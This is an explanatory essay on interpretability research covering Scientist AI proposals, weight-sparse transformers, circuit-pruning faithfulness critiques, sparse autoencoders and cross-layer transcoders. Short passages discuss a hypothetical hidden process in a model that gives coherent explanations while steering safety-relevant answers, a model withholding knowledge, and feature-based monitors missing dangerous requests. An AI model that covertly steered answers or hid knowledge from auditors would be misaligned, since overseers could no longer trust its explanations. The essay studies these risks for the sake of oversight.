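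Fields that now rely on machine learning often have far more data than that, so the last resort could be common. A steeper prior would only delay the switch, as a larger fixed λ does. A penalty that grew with the data could prevent the switch, but then the system's probabilities would no longer be the Bayesian posterior, and Bengio's argument for trusting them depends on them being close to that posterior.

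The system also favors theories that require less computation. The equations of quantum physics cover chemistry in principle, but the inference machine cannot calculate with them for large molecules, so Bengio and colleagues expect the system to prefer chemical theories there and biological theories for still larger systems. This probably helps readers, who also think about cells in biological terms, but the preference comes from the inference machine's errors. The system may use the inference machine to estimate how well a theory fits the data, and the estimate tends to be too low when the theory is hard to calculate with, which alone can make the system prefer another theory to the correct one.

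### Readable theories, opaque answers

The proposal makes the theories readable, but not the network that uses them, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. People rarely ask about an effect when they know all its causes, and any other question requires a calculation over everything it leaves out. Bengio and colleagues expect the inference machine's quick answers to often be more precise than its explanations, but generally uninterpretable. They compare the machine to a physicist who knows fluid mechanics but guesses by intuition where the water will go.

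The proposed remedy is to let users query any part of an explanation and get a finer one, which they could query in turn, much as scientists question one another's results. This is a design goal, not yet a method. The physicist example also shows how it might fail. If someone asks the physicist to justify his guess, he will talk about pressure and viscosity, and all of it may be true of the water without describing how he arrived at the guess. Finer explanations can likewise give better and better reasons for an answer while leaving out what the network computed.

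A readable theory provides some check on the answers. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, the sprinkler runs on 10% independently of the rain, and the grass is wet exactly when at least one of these happens. The grass is then wet on 28% of days, and the probability that it rained, given wet grass, is 0.20/0.28, or about 71%. If the inference machine gives 95%, anyone can show by hand that this answer doesn't follow from the theory.

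With a hundred unstated yes/no causes instead of two, a direct calculation has to cover 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Some graphs allow shortcuts, but in general people use a network because they cannot do the calculation. They could instead simulate many days from the theory, keep those that match the question, and count. That works for common circumstances, but if the circumstances occur once in a billion days, a million simulated days will probably contain no match. The check is therefore weakest for unusual situations, which an auditor may care about most.

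Averaging over theories makes the system cautious, but it also makes its answers harder to explain. If the most probable theory has a probability of 5%, the other theories carry 95% of the weight behind the answer. A person who reads only the top theory learns little about the answer, and hundreds of theories are too many to serve as a short explanation. Many of the theories may share the mechanisms that matter for a given question, which would make a summary possible, but Bengio and colleagues don't show that they will.

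LawZero's later design ties the answer more closely to the explanation. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a generator that proposes hypotheses and an estimator that assigns probabilities to them. They claim that predictions must pass through a causal model that people can inspect. A few months later, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) gave a more formal account in which this route is optional. Their Predictor may answer directly in one quick step, without a chain of reasons for people to read. Alternatively, a component called the Explainer proposes relevant statements and the Predictor averages over whether they are true, which gives people a chain of reasons to read.

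Training is meant to penalise reasons that do not support the conclusion. Suppose the question is whether a bridge will close this year, and the Explainer proposes the statement "the cables are corroded". The Predictor gives that statement a probability of 60%, and it gives closure a probability of 50% if the cables are corroded and 10% if they are not. Together these numbers imply

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34

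If the Predictor directly answers 5%, its numbers contradict one another, and the training objective penalises the contradiction. If it gives closure the same probability with and without corrosion, the numbers are consistent, but the statement about corrosion has no effect on the prediction. Readers can see this only if the system prints the conditional probabilities along with the statements.

All the numbers come from the same network, so this tests their consistency but doesn't check them independently. A Predictor that underestimated corrosion could be wrong about the bridge even if its numbers were consistent. The explanation is still more useful than a bare answer of 5% to an engineer who has inspected the cables, because she can dispute a specific claim in it and not just the final answer.

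Bengio and colleagues concede that the network may also hold beliefs that no statement in the system expresses. They consider a hidden process that gives generally coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They reply that a dangerous process would have to distort many answers in a coordinated way, and that training penalises such deviations. This argument concerns the answers and does not make the beliefs readable. According to the summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), such a system may withhold knowledge but will not lie, but an auditor looking for hidden dependencies also needs the withheld knowledge.

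### Theories written in English

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues called the choice of language for defining a theory's length an important open question. LawZero's 2026 papers use statements in natural language, including mathematics and code. This helps readers because a hidden variable has a name such as "the cables are corroded" instead of a number.

Stating theories in ordinary language also makes their length harder to define. "Inflation causes unemployment" is very short if one counts letters, but a person needs a textbook to know what it predicts. One could instead define a sentence's code length as the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to it. Familiar-sounding theories would then count as short, so the prior would favour common explanations over strange ones that happen to be correct. One could also require every theory to spell out its probabilities.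 Length would then be well defined, but many theories would turn back into tables of probabilities.

Readers may also misunderstand familiar words in an explanation. Fornasiere and colleagues rely on words being reused across many contexts to fix their meaning for the system. That should work for "rain", which appears in weather records as well as stories. It is less certain to work for "harmful", because much of the evidence about its meaning consists of people's conflicting claims. The system records such claims as "someone said X" and treats the truth of X as a hidden variable, but a reader may still take "harmful" to mean something slightly different from what the network's probabilities imply.

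A mechanism with few variables is not necessarily readable. A person can look at all eight probabilities when there are three yes/no causes, but if the three causes are continuous and each is divided into 100 levels, the table has a million entries, and there may be no short formula to replace it. Bengio and colleagues allow complex numerical formulas, which would satisfy their preference for few variables but might be no easier to read than a small network.

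A world model may also have too many mechanisms for a person to read, since a million of them would take about eight working years at one minute each. A reader with a single question needs fewer, because they can start with the variable in question and work back through its causes. But with three causes per variable, going back five steps can involve 363 other variables, and any observed effects of those variables may matter too. People could probably use such a model to look up and correct particular claims, but it is less clear that they could find an error without knowing where to look.

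### What researchers have built

Scientist AI has no known large-scale demonstration. The closest working systems are small and use generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step, for example by adding one arrow at a time to a causal graph. Training adjusts the probabilities of the steps until the network produces each finished graph with probability proportional to its score, here the prior times the fit. Scoring every graph is impractical because ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs without loops.

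Bengio and colleagues cite two studies by Deleu and colleagues, from 2022 and 2023, which used this approach to sample causal models approximately from the posterior. They add that researchers have tried these methods only on specialised theories, short enough for a network much smaller than those of leading AI companies to generate. How to scale the methods up was still an open question. They also cite 2024 work in which Edward Hu, Moksh Jain and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with a GFlowNet objective to sample chains of thought. Chains of thought are closer to theories in English, but they are not yet causal models.

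Good theories are harder to find when they are larger. Bengio and colleagues compare the network to someone who searches for mountains with only an altimeter and can learn the height of a place only by standing on it. The network may therefore never try a theory that is better than all those it has found. They suggest giving the system every existing scientific theory as a candidate, which would at least prevent it from missing what people already know, but it could still miss new theories. In the parity experiment by Shaw and colleagues, training missed a far shorter solution even though the objective favoured it. More computation brings Scientist AI closer to the right probabilities only if training approaches the best solution.

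LawZero has mostly published plans and mathematics since then. The central theorem of *Safety from Honesty* puts an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, under several assumptions, and it does not depend on anyone reading the explanations. The paper assumes that factual statements will prevail because they explain the data more compactly, but Bengio and colleagues write that this needs empirical validation. They also have no finished algorithm for converting ordinary text into the statements the system would train on.

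LawZero's *Research* page lists an experiment on another subject, which found that language models with 8 to 32 billion weights can detect when someone has disturbed their activations. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero described as essential for training and evaluating core components at scale.

Bengio described the next tests in an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit. LawZero could train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch on the new objective and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It could also fine-tune larger existing models, which would be cheaper but would lose the mathematical guarantee. He wants to show that the new objective improves honesty without reducing capability. As he describes them, neither test would measure how short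 the system's explanations are or whether people can follow them.

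## The case for training networks with few connections

In Bengio's design, the network that answers questions stays unreadable. Other researchers try to make the network itself simpler. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the softmax linear unit, in which strong activations suppress weaker ones in the same layer. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that it raised the share of units that respond to a single understandable concept without making the language model's predictions worse. But *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) points out that a unit's other concepts can be hidden in its weaker activations rather than removed. In 2023, Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark gave each unit a position in space and penalized each connection for its length, so units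 that worked together tended to end up side by side in visible modules. They tested this mostly on small problems, such as computing a short formula.

A more drastic option is to remove nearly all the connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They wanted circuits that a person could understand down to individual connections. The paper appeared at ICML, a large machine learning conference, in 2026.

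### Why few connections should help

Their models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. For each token, the network keeps a list of numbers, whose positions are called channels. Two kinds of layers read from the channels and add their results back. An MLP layer works on one token at a time and is made up of units called neurons. An attention layer carries information between tokens. Each of its heads computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for that token and every earlier one. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of its value the head copies to the current token.

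In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every neuron reads from and writes to every channel. Superposition relies on these connections. In the earlier example, two units stored three concepts. A later layer needs at least five nonzero weights to read them back, because at most one of the three directions can line up with a single unit. If each concept has its own unit, three weights are enough. Unlike a limit on units, a limit on connections therefore favours separate units.

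Gao and colleagues make the network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant. This makes the network easier to interpret but lengthens its description, which has to specify which weights are nonzero. If the total number of weights quadruples, each nonzero weight takes about two more bits to locate.

### A budget for weights

An L0 penalty provides no gradient, so Gao and colleagues fix the fraction of weights that can be nonzero. After each ordinary training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix, using the same fraction for every matrix, and set the rest to zero. The next step updates all the weights, so a weight that was set to zero can become nonzero again if its update is large enough.

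Training starts with all the weights in use, and the budget shrinks steadily over the first half of the run. Gao and colleagues also tried a smooth approximation to the L0 penalty in place of the budget, but it gave slightly higher errors at every level of sparsity. They limit activations less strictly, allowing about one in four to be nonzero. They leave one part of the network dense, a table of how often one token follows another. A person can read this table directly, and without it the network would have to use scarce connections to memorise common pairs.

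The training data was Python code written by other language models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. Most of the networks had eight layers.

### Cutting out a circuit

To measure how readable the networks were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds to them with different commands.

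For each task, the researchers search for the smallest part of the network that can still do it. They can delete individual nodes, where a node is a single neuron, a single channel within an attention head, or a single place where a layer reads from or writes to a channel. Each node gets an adjustable number that decides whether it stays. Training changes only these numbers, not the network's weights, to minimise the error on the task plus a penalty for every node kept. Deleting a node fixes its activation at its average over the training data, a procedure called mean ablation. The search has to reach an error of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct token.

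A circuit's size is its number of edges, which are the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes. When the sparse and dense networks had equal error on Python code in general, the sparse network's circuits were about 16 times smaller. When Gao and colleagues deleted only the circuit, the network did the tasks much worse.

Part of the difference in size comes from counting edges. In a dense network, nearly all the weights are nonzero, so ten nodes that write to ten others contribute a hundred edges, even if most of them hardly matter. The search removes only whole nodes, so it can't drop those edges individually. Comparing the number of nodes would be fairer.

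In a network of a given size, greater sparsity (fewer nonzero weights) makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the network larger improves this trade-off. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights predicts better and has smaller circuits. More training data also improved predictions, but it generally made the circuits larger.

### How a network closes a string

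Gao and colleagues worked through three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple, so these three are probably easier to read than most.

The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another gives a positive signal for a double mark and a negative signal for a single one.
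2. In a later attention layer, one head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. Its query is nearly constant, so at the end of the string it finds the opening mark, copies the type, and raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

Treating the query as constant is a simplification, and the researchers tested it. Removing the query raised the network's error on ordinary code by about 0.00015 per token, while replacing it with a constant raised it by only 0.000026. The constant therefore preserves about four fifths of the query's contribution.

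The four main components of this circuit (the two neurons, the channel that matches query to key, and the value channel) have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. To learn everything these components do, a person would also have to look at the other 32, which is feasible. Some nodes keep the same meaning on all kinds of code, but others don't. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without having the task in mind beforehand.

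### How a network counts brackets

In a second task, the network has to close a list with one bracket if it is flat and two if it is nested. An attention head in an early layer attends equally to all the tokens so far and averages a signal that marks opening brackets. The network uses this average as a measure of nesting depth. A later head converts this measure into a yes-or-no signal for whether the list is nested. By default, this later head attends to a dummy entry that copies nothing, and it shifts its attention away only when the average is large enough.

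Averaging is an unreliable way to count brackets, and someone who reads the circuit can predict how it will fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the network treats a list as nested when the average exceeds 0.07. After 20 tokens, one bracket gives an average of 0.05 and two give 0.10, so the network correctly classifies the first list as flat and the second as nested. But after 40 tokens, two brackets give only 0.05, so the network would probably treat a nested list as flat. A stray opening bracket in a comment before a flat list would probably make the network treat that list as nested.

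Both predicted failures occurred. A code comment with unmatched brackets caused the model to close a flat list twice, and the complete, unpruned network failed on long nested lists. This is the study's best evidence that a circuit describes the network, because the circuit predicted behaviour outside the cases used to find it. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they count in a similar way but doesn't prove it, since another method could fail on long lists too.

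This circuit is harder to find without a task. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues left out other components with another 1,217 edges. They also had to rescale two signals by hand to make up for parts they removed as redundant. They warn that using such rescaling freely can hide superposition.

The third circuit tracks a variable's type. When the code creates a variable called "current", one head copies that name onto the token that shows whether it is a set or a string. When "current" appears again, a later head uses the name to find that token and copies the type forward. The channels involved have 100 edges in total. Gao and colleagues think this circuit too may be difficult to understand without task-specific data.

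That difficulty matters for an audit. An auditor who suspects that a network counts brackets badly can write a task for it and extract the circuit, but one looking for a hidden dependency doesn't know which task to write and would have to start from the network's connections.

### What it costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Much of this gap arises because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse matrix has its few nonzero entries scattered. On an Nvidia H100 chip, the circuits for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help but think sparse networks of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones, even on specially designed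 chips.

Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in smaller models, the circuits for harder tasks contain nodes that mix several concepts, though much less than in dense models. Some nodes carry information in the strength of their signal, as the bracket average does, so a reader has to explain how strongly they respond as well as when. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

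Nobody expects to train a leading model this way. In a forum summary of the paper, Leo Gao (leogao, 2025) says the main aim is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. He hopes such a model would help with a general theory of how these systems think. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked in reply how the method would scale to circuits for a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

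In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls training readable models a downside that he accepts because it makes the circuits so clean. He mostly wants to study these models, whereas Rudin wants people to use them.

#### Few active units instead of few connections

Limiting activations instead of connections may produce readable units with less compute. Korznikov and colleagues trained a five-layer network on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 units in each MLP layer to be active for any token. They then had another language model describe each of 100 units and use the description to predict when that unit would be active. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 60.5% for a dense network with the same error on the stories.

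The sparse network needed eight times as many MLP units as the dense one to reach that error. This is much less than a factor of 100, but it compares units rather than computation, and the networks were tiny. Limiting activations keeps the list of active units short for each token, but a unit can still have thousands of connections. Korznikov and colleagues extract a separate circuit for each prompt, with a median of 12 neurons, so a person who has read one circuit doesn't know what the network will do with the next prompt. The circuits from weight-sparse models, by contrast, are meant to hold for a whole task.

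### Bridges to dense models

If people are going to use dense models, a sparse model is most valuable when it explains a dense one. Gao and colleagues therefore train some sparse models together with "bridges" to an existing dense model. A bridge stands before each attention layer and each MLP layer. One half translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half translates them back. (Sparse autoencoders, a tool for explaining ordinary networks after training, have the same structure.)

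Even with accurate translation, the sparse model could process the activations differently from the dense model, so training also runs hybrids of the two. In some, the dense model processes the text up to some layer, a bridge translates the result, and the sparse model finishes. Others start in the sparse model and finish in the dense one. The objective penalises any difference between the hybrid's final prediction and the dense model's. There are far too many ways to mix the layers to train on them all, so Gao and colleagues use only hybrids that switch once.

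The researchers then made a change they understood in the sparse model and measured its effect on the dense one. A channel in the sparse model recorded whether a string had opened with a single or double quotation mark. They took a double-quoted string, computed how that channel would differ if the string were single-quoted, and used the bridge to apply the difference to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A second test used a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's output changed in the expected direction, but less strongly.

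Both examples use four-layer models and hand-picked channels. They show that a readable channel in the sparse model corresponds to something the dense model uses, but not that the dense model computes it through the same circuit. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary and suggest training bridged sparse models on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusal, which would take fewer resources than explaining everything a large model does.

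### Describing one weight at a time

The circuits described so far were all found by starting from a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim instead asked whether a single weight has a describable role on ordinary text, which is close to asking whether people can inspect that weight on its own.

Their procedure sets one weight to zero and records where the network's predictions change. A language model examines the most affected places and writes up to 100 short computer functions for each weight, each meant to predict when the weight matters. One function, for a weight in Gao's Python model, predicts that the weight matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

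To score a function, they keep the weight only where the function predicts that it matters and remove it everywhere else. This must preserve at least 75% of the weight's effect on the network's error. They then keep the weight only where the function predicts that it doesn't matter, which must preserve at most 25%. A function that covers more than half of the text fails automatically, because otherwise a function that always predicts that the weight matters would pass. For the weight in the example, keeping it only where the word test held preserved all of the effect, and keeping it only where the test failed preserved none.

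They tested four models: one from Gao and colleagues, a matched pair (one sparse, one dense) that Jacob Drori (2026) trained for *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, and Pythia-70m, a small public language model.

| Model | Nonzero weights that pass on the original text | Nonzero weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao, sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
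| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The second column of results counts a weight only if its description held up across ten new samples of text. In the dense models, nearly all the apparent successes failed this test, so those descriptions had mostly fitted chance features of the original text. The comparison within Drori's pair is the most informative because the two models have the same architecture and training text, whereas Gao's model and Pythia differ in much more than sparsity.

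Descriptions were easier to find for the weights that matter most. About a quarter of the high-impact weights in the sparse models passed. One neuron in Gao's model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights had separate descriptions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

Still, about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model failed. Some of them may have a clear role that the test misses, because the functions depend mainly on the current token and its neighbours and can't easily express a condition like "inside an open string". The rates also differed by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the functions, although the order of the four models stayed the same. And a description that passes identifies only when a weight matters, so a reader could learn that a weight matters at "import" without learning whether it makes the next word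 more or less likely.

### Are the pruned circuits really there?

Drori retrained the sparse models on simple English stories, repeated the search for circuits, and mostly reproduced the main result. All three of his sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two tasks about pronouns, and two of the three did on a task about question marks. He counted nodes instead of edges, so the sparse models' advantage doesn't come only from Gao and colleagues' choice to count edges.

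He then asked whether these circuits are faithful, and found reasons to doubt it. Deleting nodes can create behaviour as well as reveal it. Suppose one node strongly raises the probability of a word and another lowers it by the same amount, so that the two cancel in the full network. A search that can delete either node can make the network produce the word or avoid it, whichever scores better on the task. With thousands of nodes to choose from, there are many such opportunities.

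Drori showed that the search can find a small circuit for a nonsense task the network never learned. In the ordinary version of the task, the network reads a phrase like "when leo ran to the beach," and should continue with "he", or with "she" if the name is female. In the nonsense version, the correct answer is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes, so the nonsense task was harder to extract.

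Circuits for sensible tasks had problems too. In one, the full network's attention head attended from the end of the phrase to the name. The pruned version attended equally to every token and got the right answer only because its remaining value channels were nearly inactive everywhere except at names. Pruning also changed what other nodes represented. One node distinguished questions from statements after pruning, but in the full network its signal at the end of a sentence did not differ between the two. Someone who read and understood these circuits would therefore learn something false about the full network.

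The clearest case is a task with two names, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. In all the examples that Drori used for pruning, the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full network gave the right pronoun 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it doesn't work that way. Drori ran the search 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the required error. Many of these circuits used the second name and were almost always wrong when the genders matched.

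One cause may be a rescaling step near the end of the network, which brings the signals to a standard size. Pruning weakens the signals, so the rescaling magnifies whatever is left, and a few nodes can do what many did before. When Drori fixed the rescaling at its values in the full network, the circuits became much larger, and they generalised better in one of his models but worse in another.

#### How far the criticism reaches

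Drori's models had only two layers, and he made an important change by setting deleted nodes to zero instead of their average activation, because this gave smaller circuits. He later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with them even the simple pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. A commenter on his post was surprised that averages gave larger circuits, because their own experiments had generally shown the opposite. The commenter also thought that the nodes with changed meanings were a very clear demonstration.

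Another commenter had seen similar effects when pruning other kinds of networks and proposed a stricter test. The researcher chooses which nodes to keep, and an algorithm then searches for the set of other nodes whose deletion causes the largest error. A circuit that depends on a lucky combination of deletions would fail this test.

Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness and that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter one called causal scrubbing. In that test, a node outside the circuit takes on values it had on other, randomly chosen text, instead of its average. If the node is irrelevant, this should make no difference. In early experiments, they found the test much harder to pass. They rely partly on their other check, in which deleting the circuit ruins the network's performance. That check would probably expose Drori's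 nonsense circuit, since the full network can't do the nonsense task to begin with, but it is less clear that it would expose a circuit that uses the wrong name.

Drori says his results are evidence against the pruning method but provide little evidence about sparse training. The hand-checked circuits are therefore better supported than the average over 20 tasks, especially the bracket counter, which correctly predicted mistakes of the full network. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison of circuit sizes with a pruning method that reliably finds faithful circuits, so the factor of 16 could turn out to be larger or smaller.

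### Choices that change the circuit

Even without false circuits, the extraction method affects what researchers conclude. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse transformers to choose the next step of short logical proofs. They compared the ten most important attention heads in a dense model with the ten most important in a sparse model, which had 75% of its weights set to zero. The number of heads on both lists, divided by the number on at least one list, was 0.67. That would suggest the two models share much of their circuit.

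But many heads had the same score, and the procedure broke ties in numerical order, so it tended to pick the same low-numbered heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to about 0.03. Comparing groups of connections gave 0.163, against 0.155 for a random baseline.

This is weaker evidence than it seems against the hope that sparse models can teach people about dense ones. Separately trained networks can do the same task with different heads. In an example that Sheng and Fu drew out in full, the dense and sparse models used different components but followed the same broad route from the facts of the problem to the answer. An auditor doesn't need the individual parts to match if the algorithm is the same. Sheng and Fu's sparse models also kept at least one weight in ten, so they were far denser than Gao's sparsest models.

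Sheng and Fu also found that an extracted circuit can identify nodes the model actually uses for a particular task. Some of their proofs combine two simpler rules. In the 75% sparse model, they deleted the nodes that appeared in the circuit for a combined proof but not in the circuits for its separate rules. Accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the separate rules stayed above 99%.

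They recommend that researchers report how they extracted a circuit, how they settled ties, and what a random comparison would have given. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, adds that findings should hold when the random starting point changes. Drori's 77 runs would fail that test, since the resulting circuits differ in whose gender they match the pronoun to.

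## The case for explaining ordinary networks after training

Weight-sparse networks take too much compute to replace the dense models that people use. Many researchers therefore train networks as usual and look for simplicity afterwards. Some make the explanation simple by fitting a sparse replacement to the network's activations or weights. Others think that ordinary networks are already orderly enough to read neuron by neuron. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made that claim in October 2026, and other researchers immediately disputed its significance.

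### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites another network's activations as a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Suppose a layer produces 1,000 activations for each token. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, turns them into perhaps 16,000 numbers, f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them negative. The second half, the decoder, has a fixed direction d for each of these numbers and adds up the directions in the given amounts:

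reconstruction = base + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts both halves to minimise

(distance between activations and reconstruction)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The second term is an L1 penalty on the explanation's activations instead of the network's weights. Every direction must have length one. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by halving each activation and doubling the length of its direction, which leaves their product unchanged.

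Researchers call each entry in the list, together with its direction, a feature. They also use the word for the concepts they hope to find in the network, so it is easy to forget that the two may differ. A person or a language model names a feature by looking at the texts on which the feature is most active. If a network uses superposition to store three concepts in two units, an autoencoder with three entries could in principle give each concept its own entry.

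Explaining an ordinary network after training sometimes works. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) fitted autoencoders to the early layers of an image classifier that researchers had already studied neuron by neuron. The autoencoders revealed additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set, and split some neurons with mixed meanings into parts with clearer meanings.

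### What the penalty does to the explanation

The penalty shortens the explanation, sometimes by making it inaccurate. A mild example is shrinkage. If the network represents a concept at strength s, and the autoencoder has the right direction for it, the best activation f minimises (s − f)² + λf, which gives f = s − λ/2, or 0 if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, a concept at strength 1 comes out as 0.9, and a concept at strength 0.05 comes out as 0. Many newer autoencoders avoid shrinkage by dropping the L1 term and keeping a fixed number of features active for each token.

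Feature absorption is more serious. David Chanin and colleagues gave it that name in 2024, after studying how autoencoders represent the first letters of words. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" along one direction and "is the word *short*" along another, at right angles to it. For the token "short", both concepts are present at strength 1. The autoencoder can describe this in two ways:

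| Token | Separate features | Sum of f | With absorption | Sum of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| snake | "starts with S" = 1 | 1 | "starts with S" = 1 | 1 |
| short | "starts with S" = 1, "short" = 1 | 2 | "short" = 1.41 | 1.41 |

In the second version, the direction for "short" has turned halfway towards the direction for "starts with S", so this one feature represents both concepts. (Its strength is √2 because the directions for the two concepts are at right angles.) The encoder keeps the general feature inactive by subtracting the signal for "short" from the signal for the letter. Apart from shrinkage, both versions reconstruct the activations perfectly, so they differ only in the penalty, which is lower with absorption. A limit on the number of active features would also favour absorption, because it uses one feature instead of two.

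A reader who looks at the general feature's strongest examples will label it "starts with S". The feature activates on "snake", as the label predicts, but not on "short", although the network registers the first letter in the same way for both. The same thing could happen to a feature that someone uses to flag dangerous requests. If the dictionary also contains a feature for requests about one particular poison, the general feature may not activate on those requests.

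### How many features are there?

The researcher chooses the number of features, or dictionary size, and this affects which features turn up. The arithmetic is the same as for absorption. A small dictionary may have room for "red" and "car" but not for "red car", so a red car activates two features and adds 2 to the sum. A larger dictionary has room for a separate "red car" feature, which adds only 1.41. In both cases, the network itself may represent only "red" and "car".

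Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) reported a clear case of splitting in a one-layer language model. In a dictionary of 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096, three did: one mostly to the letters, one mostly to the digits, and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The researchers learned something from the larger dictionary, because the third feature responds to a real category that they could check.

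Other splits look more like an effect of the method. In 2025, Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions found by a first. A feature for Einstein split into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", so the larger dictionaries aren't made of basic parts. They also found that smaller dictionaries are incomplete, because they miss information that larger ones capture. The features also depend on the random starting point. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in the same year that autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on the same data from different starting points, shared only about 30% of their features.

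Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an outsider's account of the disappointment that followed. Different teams produced different maps of the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" could also respond to vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection. Reconstruction scores and similar averages weren't enough to reveal these problems, because they can be fairly good even when the network has random weights and has learned nothing.

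One plan for auditing a network is to list all its features and check whether each is safe. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that it isn't clear this plan is any good unless networks consist of a definite set of features. If the list changes with the dictionary used to find the features, an auditor can check every feature on it and still not have checked the whole network.

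### Tracing a computation through several layers

A sparse autoencoder describes the state of a network at one place. To describe a step of the computation, researchers use a transcoder, which takes the input to an MLP layer and predicts its output, again through a long list of mostly inactive features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads the input to one MLP layer can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer and every later one. When a concept persists through many layers, one feature can therefore replace a series of near copies. Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this design in 2025 to diagram how a language model gets from a prompt to its answer.

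Letting features write to later layers also allows a false shortcut. For example, a network might take the name of a city and return the capital of its state. Its first layer turns "Dallas" into "Texas", and its second turns "Texas" into "Austin". For ten Texan cities, a faithful account needs eleven features: ten in the first layer that each read one city and write "Texas", and one in the second layer that reads "Texas" and writes "Austin". Two are active for any given city.

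A cross-layer transcoder can do this with ten features. Each city's feature writes "Texas" to the first layer's output and "Austin" directly to the second's. Because only one feature is active at a time, the penalty is lower, and the predicted output of every layer is still correct. But the diagram now has an arrow from Dallas to Austin and none from Texas to Austin. Replacing "Texas" with "California" inside the real network would change the answer to "Sacramento", but according to the diagram it would still be "Austin".

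*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this kind of rewriting in a toy model of true-or-false logic, where the researchers knew the real circuit. The transcoder turned multi-step circuits into sums of one-step circuits that matched the behaviour, and commonly used sparsity penalties encouraged this. The evidence for real language models is preliminary. Cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes produced sharply different explanations of the same behaviour, so at least one was wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

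The result depends on what the penalty counts. In the Dallas example, the faithful account has 22 connections, because each of its eleven features reads from one place and writes to one. The shortcut has 30, because each of its ten features reads from one place and writes to two. A penalty on connections would therefore have selected the faithful account.

#### Few connections, added afterwards

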